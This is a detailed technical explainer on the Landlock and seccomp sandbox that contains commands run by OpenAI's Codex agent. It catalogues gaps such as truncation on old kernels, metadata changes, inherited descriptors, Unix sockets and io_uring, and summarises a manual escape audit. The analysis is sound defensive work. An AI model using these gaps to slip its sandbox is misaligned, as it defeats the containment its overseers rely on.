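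### Why a program has to name the rights it handles

The list of handled rights keeps a kernel update from breaking a program that worked before. For example, a log viewer that empties its old log files might have started sandboxing itself under Linux 5.13, when Landlock could not deny truncation. Landlock can deny it in Linux 6.2, and if it did so in every sandbox, the log viewer would fail after the update even though nobody had changed the program.

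The log viewer's ruleset does not include truncation, so Linux 6.2 does not restrict truncation in that sandbox. The restriction takes effect only once the developer adds the right to the list, ideally after testing the program with it.

New programs also have to run on old kernels. If a ruleset lists a right that the kernel doesn't support, the kernel rejects the whole ruleset with the error `EINVAL`. A program therefore has to check the ABI version first and leave unsupported rights out of both the ruleset's list and its rules. Salaün strongly encourages developers to enforce the remaining rights, so that users get as much protection as their kernel allows.

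Codex leaves this work to the Landlock project's Rust library, also called `landlock`. The library goes by the ABI version rather than the kernel version because, according to a comment in its *compat.rs*, a program may be unable to read the kernel version, and distributors patch their kernels. Developers who use the library still name a fixed ABI version in their own code, because otherwise a routine library update could add rights that nobody had tested with the program.

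### The twelve versions

| ABI version | First kernel | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Rules that allow moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over `ioctl` commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Scopes, which block signals to processes outside the sandbox and connections to their abstract Unix sockets |
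| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for logging denied actions |
| 8 | 7.0 | Enforcement on all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Control over connecting to Unix sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP ports, and a way to keep expected denials out of the log |
| 11 | 7.3 or 7.4 | A flag that sets `no_new_privs` in the same call that enforces the ruleset |
| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Control over the use of capabilities and namespaces |

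`ioctl` is a catch-all system call for device-specific commands, such as changing a camera's settings. An abstract Unix socket has a name but no file, so rules about files can't cover it. Linux divides an administrator's rights into separate capabilities, such as the power to reconfigure the network.

The kernel releases for ABI versions 1 to 10 come from *compat.rs*, and the kernel documentation agrees with the later entries. Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.0 covers enforcement on all threads, the kernel documentation for 7.1 includes the access right for pathname Unix sockets, and Salaün's documentation for 7.2 ends with version 10. All ten versions are in stable kernels.

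Salaün's documentation of October 2026 describes versions 11 and 12 without naming the kernel each one needs. In July, Suess's patch *landlock: Add LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NO_NEW_PRIVS* raised the ABI version from 10 to 11. The series *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, from the same month, made the same change, but its features later became version 12, so ABI numbers in proposals are provisional.

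Suess was still revising the `no_new_privs` patch in August. An automatic notice, *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), confirms that Landlock's changes for Linux 7.3 were in the main kernel by 21 August, but doesn't list them, so the flag may have been included in 7.3 or left for 7.4. Version 12 probably belongs to 7.4, since its documentation dates from October, well after 7.3 had closed to new features. Linux 7.4 was still in testing on 8 November, when Linus Torvalds announced its second release candidate (*Linux 7.4-rc2*, 2026). At the usual pace of one candidate a week, the final release is not due before mid-December.

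### What a command can still do on an older kernel

The gaps below affect Codex only when it uses Landlock, as it does in versions before 0.115.0 and in later versions with `use_legacy_landlock` enabled. Bubblewrap's read-only mounts do not depend on the Landlock version.

On ABI 4, which Linux 6.7 to 6.9 provide, Codex loses only the restriction on `ioctl`. Its rule for `/` lets a sandboxed command open devices for reading if the user's ordinary permissions allow it. The rule does not include the `ioctl` right, so from Linux 6.10 onwards Landlock refuses most device-specific `ioctl` calls. Earlier kernels allow them, so a sandboxed command could, for instance, change a webcam's settings.

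Terminals are a more serious case. Salaün notes that certain `ioctl` commands have traditionally let one program control others on the same terminal, although modern kernels reserve them for administrators by default. ABI 5 only partly addresses this concern, because the right covers only devices opened after the ruleset takes effect. A terminal connection that the command inherits is exempt.

ABI 3, in Linux 6.2 to 6.6, gives Codex the same protection as ABI 4. ABI 4 adds only control over TCP ports, which Codex handles with its seccomp filter instead.

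On ABI 2, in Linux 5.19 to 6.1, Landlock can't deny truncation, so a command can empty any file that the user may write to, even in `read-only` mode. In Ana's case, it could wipe `~/notes/ideas.txt` or `~/.bashrc`. It still couldn't write new text into either file, so an attacker couldn't plant a command in her shell configuration.

Landlock also blocks the most likely accident, a shell command such as `make > ~/notes/ideas.txt`. The shell tries to open the file for writing, and Landlock refuses before the file is emptied. Only programs that truncate a file without opening it for writing can exploit the hole. Ordinary tools rarely do that, so the hole matters more against a hostile command than a careless one.

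ABI 1, in Linux 5.13 to 5.18, has the same gaps and also blocks every move between directories, even inside a writable project. Codex can't add a rule to allow these moves. The `mv` command falls back to copying the file, but some other tools fail, including `git mv`, which relies on the kernel to rename the file.

### How the Rust library treats missing rights

The library offers three ways to deal with a right that the kernel lacks, and its documentation, *landlock 0.4.5* on Docs.rs, sets out the differences:

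| Setting | If the kernel lacks a requested right |
|---|---|
| Best effort | The library drops that right and enforces the others. |
| Soft requirement | The library silently gives up the whole ruleset. |
| Hard requirement | The library returns an error. |

Codex uses best effort, the default. On ABI 1, the library drops the file-moving right from the list, and the kernel enforces the 13 rights it supports. A library test in *landlock 0.4.5* checks that a ruleset that handles executing and moving files is reported as `PartiallyEnforced` on ABI 1 and as `FullyEnforced` from ABI 2.

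Dropping a right normally means that the command may do more. Here it makes no difference, because the kernel denies these moves anyway.

The documentation uses the same right to explain the soft requirement. A program that needs to move files between directories may be better off with no sandbox than with one that breaks it, and the soft requirement makes that possible. But Codex refuses to run a command if the kernel has enforced none of the ruleset, so with a soft requirement for the file-moving right, every sandboxed command would fail on Linux 5.13 to 5.18.

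A hard requirement for all of version 5 would stop commands on every kernel before 6.10. For security software that launches untrusted programs, as Codex does, the library's documentation suggests requiring the version 1 rights and treating later ones as optional. Codex already gets this minimum in practice, because the rights it requests include all those in version 1, which any kernel with Landlock enabled can enforce.

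OpenAI could have required at least version 3, which would have guaranteed protection against truncation but excluded kernels such as Debian 12's 6.1. Best effort seems reasonable for a tool that must run on many machines, but users should know when enforcement is only partial. The library's documentation suggests that programs log partial enforcement or tell the user. In *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, the copy of OpenAI's code from about May 2026, the function that applies the ruleset treats partial enforcement as success and gives no message.

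A sandbox that can disappear without an error is also easier to sabotage. XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, added a Landlock sandbox in version 5.6.0. According to the Landlock project's newsletter, an attacker who had become an XZ maintainer disabled the sandbox in early 2024 by tampering with the configuration check for Landlock. The XZ developers repaired the check in version 5.6.2. The cause was the program's configuration rather than an old kernel, but in both cases the program runs normally and its user has no reason to suspect that a restriction is missing.

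### Features that Codex does not use

Codex would gain little from several features outside its ruleset. Its helper has one thread when it applies the restrictions, so it doesn't need the all-thread enforcement that version 8 added. The flag from version 11 saves a step for programs that use Landlock alone, but Codex has to set `no_new_privs` earlier anyway for the seccomp filter.

Scopes would be more useful. On the Landlock path, a command can send signals to the user's other processes, so it can stop an editor or Codex itself. The signal scope, added in version 6, would let the command signal only processes inside the sandbox. The Unix socket controls in versions 6 and 9 would mainly help users who have turned on network access, because the seccomp filter otherwise blocks the `connect` system call.

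Users of the Landlock path probably notice another problem more often, which is that a command fails with "Permission denied" and nothing in the message points to Landlock. The logging settings of version 7 would help with this. Since Linux 6.15, the kernel can record denied actions in the audit log, including the missing right and the object concerned, as the Landlock project explains in a later newsletter. By default, it records denials only for the program that restricted itself, and stops when another program replaces it. Codex's helper restricts itself and then becomes the requested command, so the command's denials are not logged. The library's `log_new_exec` setting includes them, and its documentation describes the setting as useful but noisy for sandboxing tools. The copy of Codex's code does not use it.

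With version 12, Codex could stop sandboxed commands from creating user namespaces, which would expose less of the kernel to attack. A blanket ban could break developers' tests, since some browsers and container tools used in them rely on user namespaces.

To use any of these features, OpenAI would have to change the ruleset, test it again, and use a recent enough library. Release 0.4.5 of the library supports Landlock ABI versions up to 7, and the newer *compat.rs* supports versions up to 10, so versions 11 and 12 would need another library update.

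### Which version a machine has

The distribution gives a first indication. This table lists the kernels with which some common distributions first appeared, and assumes that Landlock is enabled:

| Distribution | Original kernel | ABI version | Missing from Codex's ruleset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 LTS | 5.15 | 1 | Control over truncation and `ioctl`; moves between directories always fail |
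| Debian 12 | 6.1 | 2 | Control over truncation and `ioctl` |
| Ubuntu 24.04 LTS | 6.8 | 4 | Control over `ioctl` |
| Debian 13 | 6.12 | 6 | Nothing |
| Ubuntu 26.04 LTS | 7.0 | 8 | Nothing |

A particular machine may run a newer kernel. Ubuntu offers later kernels for its long-term releases, and an up-to-date Ubuntu 22.04 desktop may well run 6.8. Red Hat copies selected features into the older kernels of its enterprise distribution, so the version number there is a poor guide to Landlock support. A container uses its host's kernel, so a Debian 13 container on a machine with Linux 5.15 has ABI 1.

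It is safer to ask the kernel directly. On ordinary 64-bit Intel, AMD and ARM machines with Python installed, this command prints the ABI version:

```
python3 -c 'import ctypes; print(ctypes.CDLL(None).syscall(444, None, 0, 1))'
```

The number 444 stands for the system call `landlock_create_ruleset`. The final 1 makes the kernel return its ABI version instead of creating a ruleset, so the command changes nothing. A result of 5 or more means the kernel supports every right in Codex's ruleset, and -1 means Landlock is unavailable.

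### Errata

Two kernels with the same ABI version can behave differently because one may contain fixes that the other lacks. The kernel developers number the fixes that programs might need to know about and call them errata; Salaün's documentation of October 2026 lists four. Erratum 3 concerns bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second place in the filesystem. If a program is working in a directory beneath such a mount and somebody moves that directory out of the part that the mount covers, the directory becomes "disconnected". The kernel then no longer passes the mount point when it goes up through the directory's parents to collect the rights. Before the fix, a program could exploit this to gain more rights to a file by moving or linking it. Fixed kernels also include the rights along the path of the mount.

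A program can use the same system call that returns the ABI version to find out which errata the kernel has fixed. Salaün advises nearly all developers against checking, because a program that turned off its sandbox on an unfixed kernel would protect the user less than a slightly flawed sandbox would. Codex's Landlock code doesn't check for errata, so users have to rely on kernel updates for these fixes.

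## What lies outside Landlock's reach?

Codex's Landlock ruleset leaves gaps for three reasons. Landlock has no access right for some actions, such as changing a file's permissions. It can restrict others, such as sending signals, on newer kernels, but only if a program requests it, and Codex does not. Codex also deliberately allows some things that Landlock could deny, most importantly reading the whole disk. Closing a gap takes a change by the kernel developers, OpenAI or the user, depending on the reason for it. Many of the gaps matter only on the legacy Landlock path, because bubblewrap's read-only mounts and separate namespaces cover them.

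### Changes to metadata

Besides its contents, a file has metadata, such as its owner, its permissions and the time of its last change. Landlock mainly protects the contents. In the kernel's documentation of October 2026, Salaün lists nine families of system calls that include actions Landlock cannot yet restrict:

| System calls | What they do |
|---|---|
| `chmod`, `chown` | Change a file's permissions, or its owner and group |
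| `setxattr` | Attach extra named values to a file |
| `utime` | Change the recorded times of last access and last change |
| `stat`, `access` | Report a file's size, owner and times, or whether the caller may use it |
| `chdir` | Change the directory in which a process is working |
| `flock`, `fcntl` | Lock an open file, or change how its descriptor behaves |

Landlock's main check happens when a program opens a file. `chmod` can change a file's permissions by path without opening the file, so it doesn't trigger this check. Landlock has separate checks for deleting and moving files but none for changing metadata, so OpenAI could not close the gap by requesting more rights. Landlock also doesn't restrict `flock` and `fcntl`, because they act on a descriptor after the kernel has already allowed the program to open the file.

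Only a file's owner or an administrator may change its permissions, but a sandboxed command runs as Ana, who owns her files. On the Landlock path, even in `read-only` mode, a command that can't edit `~/notes/ideas.txt` can make the file readable to other users of the machine or remove Ana's own permission to open it. It can also change the modification time of a source file, which build tools such as `make` use to decide what to recompile. Such changes are less serious than losing a file's contents but easier to miss, since Git records little metadata beyond whether a file is executable. `chown` is less of a concern because an ordinary user can't transfer files to another user and can only move them between groups that the user belongs to.

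The seccomp filter in *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, the copy of OpenAI's code from about May 2026, has no rule for changing file permissions, owners, extended attributes or timestamps. When Bubblewrap mounts a directory read-only, the kernel refuses all four kinds of change there, although programs can still look up metadata and lock files.

### Files that are already open

Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before enforcing the ruleset. Permission to truncate a file or send commands to a device is also set when the file or device is opened, and this permission stays with the descriptor even if another process receives it. A program outside the sandbox can therefore pass a sandboxed command an open file that the command could not have opened itself.

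Codex needs this behaviour because a command writes its output to channels that were open before the restrictions began. The risk is a descriptor left open by mistake. Codex's own code is unlikely to leak one, because Rust's standard library marks the files it opens so that the kernel closes them when a new program starts. A descriptor that Codex inherited from the program that started it has no such mark, and the function that applies the Landlock ruleset doesn't check for inherited descriptors.

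Landlock controls access to a file through rules on the directories above it. Pipes, which carry data from one program to another, have no place in the directory tree, so no rule can cover them. The same is true of a socket once a program has it open. A program may still be able to reach another program's pipes through `/proc`, a virtual filesystem where the kernel lists each process's open descriptors.

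Landlock closes most of this gap indirectly. To open another process's descriptors through `/proc`, a program needs permission to trace that process, which means inspecting and controlling it as a debugger does. Landlock lets a sandboxed process trace only processes that have the same restrictions or additional ones. A command can therefore reach the pipes of a program it started, but not those of Codex or Ana's editor. Every Landlock ruleset includes this protection, so Codex doesn't have to request it. It complements the seccomp filter, which blocks the `ptrace` system call but lets programs open files, including those in `/proc`.

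### Commands to devices

Landlock has a single right for nearly all the `ioctl` commands that device drivers implement. A program that needs to query a device therefore also gets the power to reconfigure it. Until finer control exists, Salaün advises developers to grant the right only on files where it is needed.

Codex nearly follows this advice. It grants the right on `/dev/null` and beneath the writable roots, which rarely contain devices. On Linux 6.10 or later, the coarse control therefore tends to make the sandbox too strict. A program that opens a device only to read its settings may get an error. Programs that compute on a graphics card normally fail too, because they must open the card for writing and send it ioctl commands.

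Landlock's `ioctl` right covers only devices, so it doesn't restrict commands on ordinary files. Even on devices, Landlock always allows a few general commands, such as the one that gets a filesystem's block size.

### Mounts and layers

Landlock's ban on changing mounts holds even inside a user namespace, where a process would otherwise be allowed to make such changes. Without the ban, a process could rearrange the directory tree so that a protected file appeared beneath a writable directory. A test that starts a container usually fails on the Landlock path because containers need their own mounts. Landlock still allows `chroot`, which changes the directory that a process treats as `/`. This shouldn't widen the process's access, because the rules are attached to the directories, not to their names.

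The ban doesn't affect mounts that already exist. If Ana has bind-mounted a shared folder inside `~/shop`, the rule on `shop` lets commands write to that folder. Rules don't carry over in the same way with OverlayFS, the filesystem Docker commonly uses to combine a read-only image with a writable layer. A rule on one of the source directories doesn't apply to the combined view, or vice versa. Anyone who uses such mounts should check what appears beneath the writable roots.

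A program that reaches the limit of 16 stacked rulesets keeps the restrictions it inherited, so the limit is more a compatibility problem than a gap in protection. Salaün advises programs that launch others to build one careful ruleset instead of adding layers, as Codex does.

### Controls that Codex does not request

The ruleset in the May 2026 copy handles only the filesystem rights of ABI version 5. Other parts of the sandbox make up for some of the controls that it leaves out:

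| Action | Landlock version with a control | Cover on the Landlock path | Cover with bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending signals to the user's other processes | 6 | None | Separate process namespace |
| Connecting to abstract Unix sockets | 6 | Seccomp filter, if the network is off | Seccomp filter and separate network namespace, if the network is off |
| Connecting to Unix sockets with a path | 9 | Seccomp filter, if the network is off | Seccomp filter, if the network is off |
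| Creating more namespaces | 12 | No rule in the seccomp filter | No rule in the seccomp filter |

Landlock's file rules can't block signals, because a program sends a signal to a process number, not a path. Landlock's signal scope can block them, but it allows no exceptions. If Codex used it, a command could not stop a test server that an earlier command had left running, because each command has its own Landlock restrictions. Codex could still stop any command, because the scope restricts only signals sent from inside the sandbox.

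**Unix sockets.** A service at the other end of a Unix socket acts with its own rights, not those of the sandboxed command. Docker's background service, for instance, usually runs as root, so a command that can control it is effectively unconfined. The Unix socket right in Landlock version 9 covers both connections and messages sent to a socket without connecting first. The seccomp filter only partly restricts such messages.

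The stricter filter for proxied traffic blocks new Unix sockets. OpenAI added it in February 2026 with pull request 11293, *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*. The filter works only with bubblewrap, and the pull request leaves the Landlock path unchanged.

With full network access and no proxy, there is no filter, so commands can connect to any path-based Unix socket that is visible to them and that Ana has permission to use. Bubblewrap's read-only mounts don't prevent this, because connecting to a socket doesn't change the filesystem. A user who turns on the network to download packages may not expect that to also open up local services.

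Landlock could restrict sockets more finely. A rule can allow one particular socket path, and a command can still connect to sockets that its own programs create. A test could then start a database server and connect to it, but not to the user's real database. The scope for abstract sockets also lets a command connect to its own sockets, but neither it nor the scope for signals allows exceptions for anything outside the sandbox.

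`no_new_privs` doesn't stop a command from gaining privileges inside a new user namespace, because the flag takes effect only when a process starts a program. Landlock's file rules still apply there, so the command can't access more files, but it can reach more kernel code and any bugs in it.

Landlock version 12 has one control for namespaces and another for capabilities. Salaün warns that using only one of them leaves a way to reach this kernel code. A process can still use the namespaces it already belongs to. On kernels that support these controls, Codex could therefore let bubblewrap finish its work and then have the inner helper forbid new namespaces.

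### What Codex allows by choice

Codex lets commands read the whole disk, and the network ban doesn't fully contain what they read. If a command prints a password from a configuration file, Codex returns the output to the model over its own unrestricted connection, so the password leaves the machine even though the sandbox hasn't failed.

Users can narrow the default with permission profiles, which OpenAI had documented by June 2026. A profile can make chosen files unreadable, by exact path or name pattern, while the workspace stays writable. Profiles are a good way to protect local secrets, but they work only with bubblewrap.

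### An audit of Landlock and seccomp

*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, 2025), a paper from astrophysics, is the closest thing to an independent test of this combination. It describes sandboxing programs for science gateways, websites through which researchers run scientific software on somebody else's computers. This software is often large and old, and domain scientists wrote much of it with little thought for security. A malicious input file might exploit a bug and take control of the running program.

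Researchers added Landlock and seccomp to three astrophysics programs: the Einstein Toolkit and Octo-Tiger, which simulate stars, and FUKA, which computes starting conditions for pairs of neutron stars. The programs spread their work over many processes, which must connect to one another at the start. Each program therefore makes its connections first, then restricts itself, and only then reads the user's input. The connections keep working because Landlock doesn't restrict descriptors that are already open. In a timing test with Octo-Tiger, a run took about 92 seconds with or without Landlock.

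The team also tried to get around Landlock by hand:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| List directories that the rules did not allow | Landlock refused. |
| Find out whether guessed file names exist in those directories | This remained possible. |
| Gain administrator rights with `sudo`, in several ways | Every attempt failed. |
| Start a shell from inside a text editor | The shell opened, but under the same restrictions. |
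| Send data over UDP | Landlock did not restrict it. |

Guessing file names is an example of the metadata gap. On Codex's Landlock path, this reveals nothing new because commands are already allowed to list directories, but it could reveal which files exist in a sandbox meant to hide them.

Landlock cannot restrict `chmod`, so it could not have blocked the `chmod` on the `sudo` program, as Brandt and colleagues say it did. Ordinary file permissions are a more likely cause, since `sudo` normally belongs to the administrator. Even if the change had succeeded, `no_new_privs` would have kept `sudo` from granting extra privileges. The tested version of Landlock, ABI 4, also could not restrict Unix sockets, although the paper says Landlock can.

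The main weakness the team found was UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. Computers commonly use UDP to look up domain names, and an attacker can hide stolen data in these lookups, so a sandbox that blocks only TCP can still leak data. The team therefore added a seccomp filter to block UDP. Landlock version 10 can now control UDP ports, but a seccomp filter also works on the many machines with older kernels. Codex has never depended on Landlock for this, because its own filter blocks both TCP and UDP sockets while the network is off.

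They also used seccomp to forbid mounting, out of concern about bind mounts made before Landlock starts. Landlock already forbids new mounts, so the filter is a second barrier against those, but it can't undo an existing mount.

The audit is encouraging about the kernel features but is weak evidence about sandboxing a coding agent. It describes a handful of manual attempts, not a systematic search, and nobody tested Codex's ruleset. The scientific programs also each do one fixed job, so their rules can be narrow. For example, the public-facing part of the FUKA gateway is allowed to read only eight listed files and directories, accept connections on one port, and connect to one other port. Codex, however, has to let commands read the whole disk and run almost any program.

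Another part of the same gateway is more like Codex because it starts other programs. It submits jobs through Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, and Slurm would inherit any restrictions placed on this part of the gateway. Slurm needed so many different permissions that the team could not find a working set of rules in the time they had, so they left this part without a sandbox. Codex avoids the problem by using much broader rules, which provide less protection.

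Brandt and colleagues did not test attacks that exhaust a machine's resources. Landlock and seccomp, as they used them, don't limit how many processes a program starts or how many files it opens. Neither do Codex's rules, so a runaway test can slow down the computer or fill the disk from inside the workspace. Linux has separate resource limits for this, such as control groups, which cap what a set of processes may use.

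Kernel bugs can defeat Landlock. A 2026 revision of the paper names two recent attacks, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, that alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file the attacker can read. Landlock can't stop these attacks, and only a kernel update removes the bugs. Landlock's read rules could at least limit which files the attacks can alter, but Codex's ruleset lets a command read everything Ana can.

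## How does the seccomp filter block the network?

Codex's Landlock ruleset covers only files, so a separate seccomp filter keeps sandboxed commands off the network, mainly by stopping them from creating internet sockets. Programs need these sockets to look up domain names, open connections or send packets. In *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, the copy of OpenAI's code from about May 2026, the standard rules cover 21 system calls. They always block 19 of them, and block the other two depending on the kind of socket.

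### What the filter can see

Seccomp filters are programs in BPF, a small instruction set that programmers first used to sort network packets. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, a filter can read the following at each system call:

- the number of the system call
- a code for the processor architecture whose conventions the program used
- the address of the machine instruction that made the call
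- up to six arguments, as plain 64-bit numbers.

The filter can allow a call, kill the process or make the call fail with a chosen error number. Codex's filter allows a call by default and makes it fail with `EPERM` ("Operation not permitted") if a rule matches. A program can often cope with an error. For instance, a package manager may continue with the packages it has already downloaded, and a test suite can report one failed test and run the rest.

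OpenAI writes the rules with a Rust library, seccompiler, which translates them into BPF. As docs.rs' *Seccompiler* explains, a condition compares one argument with a fixed value, and a rule matches if all its conditions are true. If a call has several rules, one match is enough. A call with an empty list of rules always matches. The result for Codex is a short procedure:

1. If the call uses the wrong architecture's conventions, kill the process.
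2. If the call's number is not on the list, allow the call.
3. If the number is on the list without any rules, return `EPERM`.
4. If it has rules, return `EPERM` if one of them matches, and otherwise allow the call.

The filter refuses any system call that matches a rule, so to allow only Unix sockets, OpenAI wrote a rule that matches every other kind of socket.

`socket` takes the kind of socket as a 32-bit number, but the filter receives it in a 64-bit field. The kernel ignores the upper half of that field when it carries out the call. Codex compares only the lower half, so the filter always checks the same value that the kernel uses.

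### The architecture check

System call numbers differ between processors. `socket` is number 41 on x86-64, the usual architecture of Intel and AMD machines, and 198 on ARM64. Many x86-64 systems also run 32-bit programs, for which 41 means `dup`, a call that copies a file descriptor. A filter that checked only the number would stop a 32-bit program from copying descriptors and let its network calls through. *Seccomp BPF*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls this the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

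Seccompiler puts an architecture check at the start of every filter, so the filter kills a 32-bit program at its first system call, though few developers still need such programs. According to the manual page, two calling conventions on x86-64 processors share one architecture code. The check cannot distinguish them, so a list of refused calls has to account for both.

Codex supports the seccomp filter only on x86-64 and ARM64. In a build for any other processor, the helper would stop with an error when it tried to create the filter, so the command would not run. The limit comes from Codex's own code, since seccompiler also supports 64-bit RISC-V, and it presumably reflects the machines for which OpenAI publishes Codex.

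### The calls that the filter refuses

| System calls | When the filter refuses them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| `socket`, `socketpair` | For every kind of socket except Unix sockets | Create a socket, or two connected ones |
| `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `accept4` | Always | Connect to an address, claim one, or wait for and accept connections |
| `sendto`, `sendmmsg`, `recvmmsg` | Always | Send a message to an address, or handle several messages at once |
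| `getsockname`, `getpeername`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt`, `shutdown` | Always | Query, configure or close down a connection |
| `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | Always | Hand the kernel a queue of operations |
| `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Always | Control another process, or read and write its memory |

Programs create sockets with the `socket` system call. Its first argument is the address family, a number that identifies the kind of socket. It is 1 for Unix sockets, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. The filter blocks every family except 1, including Bluetooth and netlink, which programs use to query the kernel about network settings. Commands such as `ip addr` therefore fail, even though `ip addr` only lists the machine's addresses.

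Connections within the machine use the same address families as connections to the internet, so if the tests for Ana's shop start a web server on `127.0.0.1`, the machine's address for itself, the filter blocks the server's socket. This is probably the side effect web developers notice most. They can run such tests outside the sandbox after approval, or turn on network access.

**Using sockets.** A command can create a Unix socket but can't call `connect` on it. The filter blocks `connect` for every socket family because it receives only a descriptor number and a pointer to the address, which don't show whether the service is local or remote. For internet traffic, the rules on using sockets are mostly a backup in case a command obtains a network socket without creating it.

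**io_uring** is a faster way to do input and output. A program places requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. The requests can include connecting and sending, and on newer kernels, creating a socket. They don't make `connect` or `socket` calls that seccomp could check, so a filter that allowed io_uring could not enforce its other network rules. Codex blocks all three system calls that set up and run the queue. Programs that use io_uring only to read files faster also lose it and have to use ordinary calls.

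The filter blocks `ptrace`, which a command could use to try to take control of an unrestricted program and make it use the network. Before Linux 4.8, a process could also use `ptrace` to escape from a seccomp sandbox, according to the manual page. Blocking it prevents the debugger `gdb` and the tracing tool `strace` from working normally in the sandbox.

### A download and a code checker

Suppose a command in Ana's session runs `wget https://example.com/prices.csv` with the network off.

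1. The C library, which looks up domain names for `wget`, reads its settings from files such as `/etc/resolv.conf`. The filter has no rule against reading files.
2. On some systems, the library then tries a local cache of names through a Unix socket. The filter lets it create the socket but refuses `connect`, and the library carries on without the cache.
3. The library calls `socket` with address family 2 to contact a name server. The call is on the list, and 2 is not the number for Unix sockets, so the rule matches.
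4. The kernel returns `EPERM` without creating a socket, and `wget` gives up.

No packet leaves the machine. `wget` usually reports that it could not resolve the host address, so Ana might suspect a fault in her name server. If the web address used a numeric IP address, `wget` would skip the lookup and fail when it tried to open the socket for the download.

`cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common mistakes, needs sockets to communicate with the helper processes it starts. It uses a socket pair, two Unix sockets that the kernel creates already connected to each other. The pair has no address, so an outside program can't connect to it.

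1. The first process calls `socketpair` with address family 1. The call is on the list, but its rule matches only other families, so the filter allows it.
2. The process starts a helper, which inherits one end of the pair.
3. The helper sends data with `write`, the same call that programs use for files.
4. The first process receives the data with `recvfrom`, which is not on the list.

Neither process needs `connect`, `bind` or `accept`, but steps 1 and 4 both failed until August 2025. In *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox*, Thompson (2025) traced the system calls and found that the kernel returned `EPERM` for `socketpair` and for an attempt to read eight bytes with `recvfrom`. Thompson's change, pull request 2309, allowed both calls and made `cargo clippy` work in the sandbox.

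### How the rules changed

Pull request 2309 also fixed the rule for `socket`, which had refused Unix sockets although OpenAI meant to allow them. A new test sends a ten-byte message through a socket pair in a read-only sandbox and reads it back. Thompson thought `recvfrom` should be safe because a command can't open a new network socket, but added that OpenAI should check whether a command could inherit an open one.

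A sandboxed program could still use a socket that is already open, because the filter doesn't restrict `read` and `write`, which work on any open socket. A separate network namespace would not prevent this either, since a socket stays in the namespace where a program created it. As with open files, the main risk is a descriptor that Codex itself inherited.

Bolin loosened the rules again in December 2025 with pull request 7779, *fix: allow sendmsg(2) and recvmsg(2) syscalls in our Linux sandbox*. It changes the seccomp rules in `landlock.rs`, although it refers to the "default Landlock policy". The two calls send and receive messages on a socket. Without them, OpenAI's MCP server `shell-tool-mcp` could not run on Linux with its Bash process in a read-only sandbox.

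Bolin believed that OpenAI had originally refused the calls out of caution. He argued that the sandbox should keep dangerous file descriptors away from a command instead of restricting each call that can use one. This argument is convincing for internet traffic, because `sendmsg` can't send any without an internet socket, and `write` can already send data on a connected one.

He also argued that `send` and `recv` provide comparable abilities. This is true for receiving, but on x86-64 and ARM64 the C library implements `send` with the system call `sendto`, which the filter still blocks. A program can therefore use `write` or `sendmsg` on its socket pair but gets an error from `send`. Unlike `write`, `sendmsg` can also pass an open file descriptor to another process and address a message to certain Unix sockets without connecting first. Pull request 7779 therefore left network traffic blocked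 but gave commands a little more access to local services.

OpenAI's filter has blocked the three io_uring system calls since 6 February 2026, when *fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy* (viyatb-oai, 2026) added them without giving a reason. Before then, the network ban was incomplete on kernels that let ordinary users run io_uring.

Pull request 20001, *fix(network-proxy): harden linux proxy bridge helpers* (viyatb-oai, 2026), from 28 April, protected the memory of the proxy bridge's processes. The filter already refused `ptrace`, and the pull request made it also refuse `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, which can reach another process's memory without `ptrace`. The listed tests passed on a Mac, but an attempt there to check the code for Linux failed because a compiler was missing. OpenAI presumably relied on its automated Linux builds to find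 any errors.

### The rules for traffic through the proxy

The standard rules would also block traffic to Codex's own proxy, because a command needs an internet socket to connect to it. In February 2026, pull request 11293 therefore added a second rule set, `ProxyRouted`, and named the standard one `Restricted`.

| System calls | `Restricted` | `ProxyRouted` |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Unix sockets only | IPv4 and IPv6 sockets only |
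| `socketpair` | Unix sockets only | No Unix sockets |
| `connect`, `bind`, `sendto` and the other calls for using sockets | Refused | Allowed |
| io_uring, `ptrace` and access to other processes' memory | Refused | Refused |

The `socket` rule in `ProxyRouted` has two conditions, that the family is not IPv4 and that it is not IPv6. The filter refuses the call only if both are true, so it allows IPv4 and IPv6 sockets.

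The filter cannot tell which address a command connects to, so it can't by itself send traffic to the proxy. The isolated network namespace does that part. A download tool that uses the proxy settings goes through these steps:

1. It creates an IPv4 socket, which the filter allows.
2. It connects to a port on `127.0.0.1`, where a bridge process is listening inside the namespace.
3. The bridge passes the data through a Unix socket to a second process outside the namespace.
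4. The second process passes it to the proxy, which applies the user's list of domains.

A tool that ignores the proxy settings can still create a socket, but its connection fails because the namespace has no route to the outside. The filter blocks new Unix sockets because, according to a comment in the code, a command could otherwise use them to bypass the bridge.

That ban also covers socket pairs. Under the May 2026 rules, `cargo clippy` should fail in proxy mode at the same `socketpair` call that stopped it before August 2025. A user who turns on the proxy to let a build download packages may then find that a tool that never uses the network has stopped working. OpenAI could allow socket pairs in proxy mode without allowing other Unix sockets, since the two have separate rules. It would first have to consider `sendmsg`, which can also send from one end of certain pairs to a local socket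 outside the pair.

Codex selects the rule set from the network policy and the state of the proxy:

| Situation | Filter |
|---|---|
| Network off, no proxy | `Restricted` |
| Full network access, no proxy | None |
| Proxy required, and the bridge is in use | `ProxyRouted` |
| Proxy required, but the bridge is not in use | `Restricted` |

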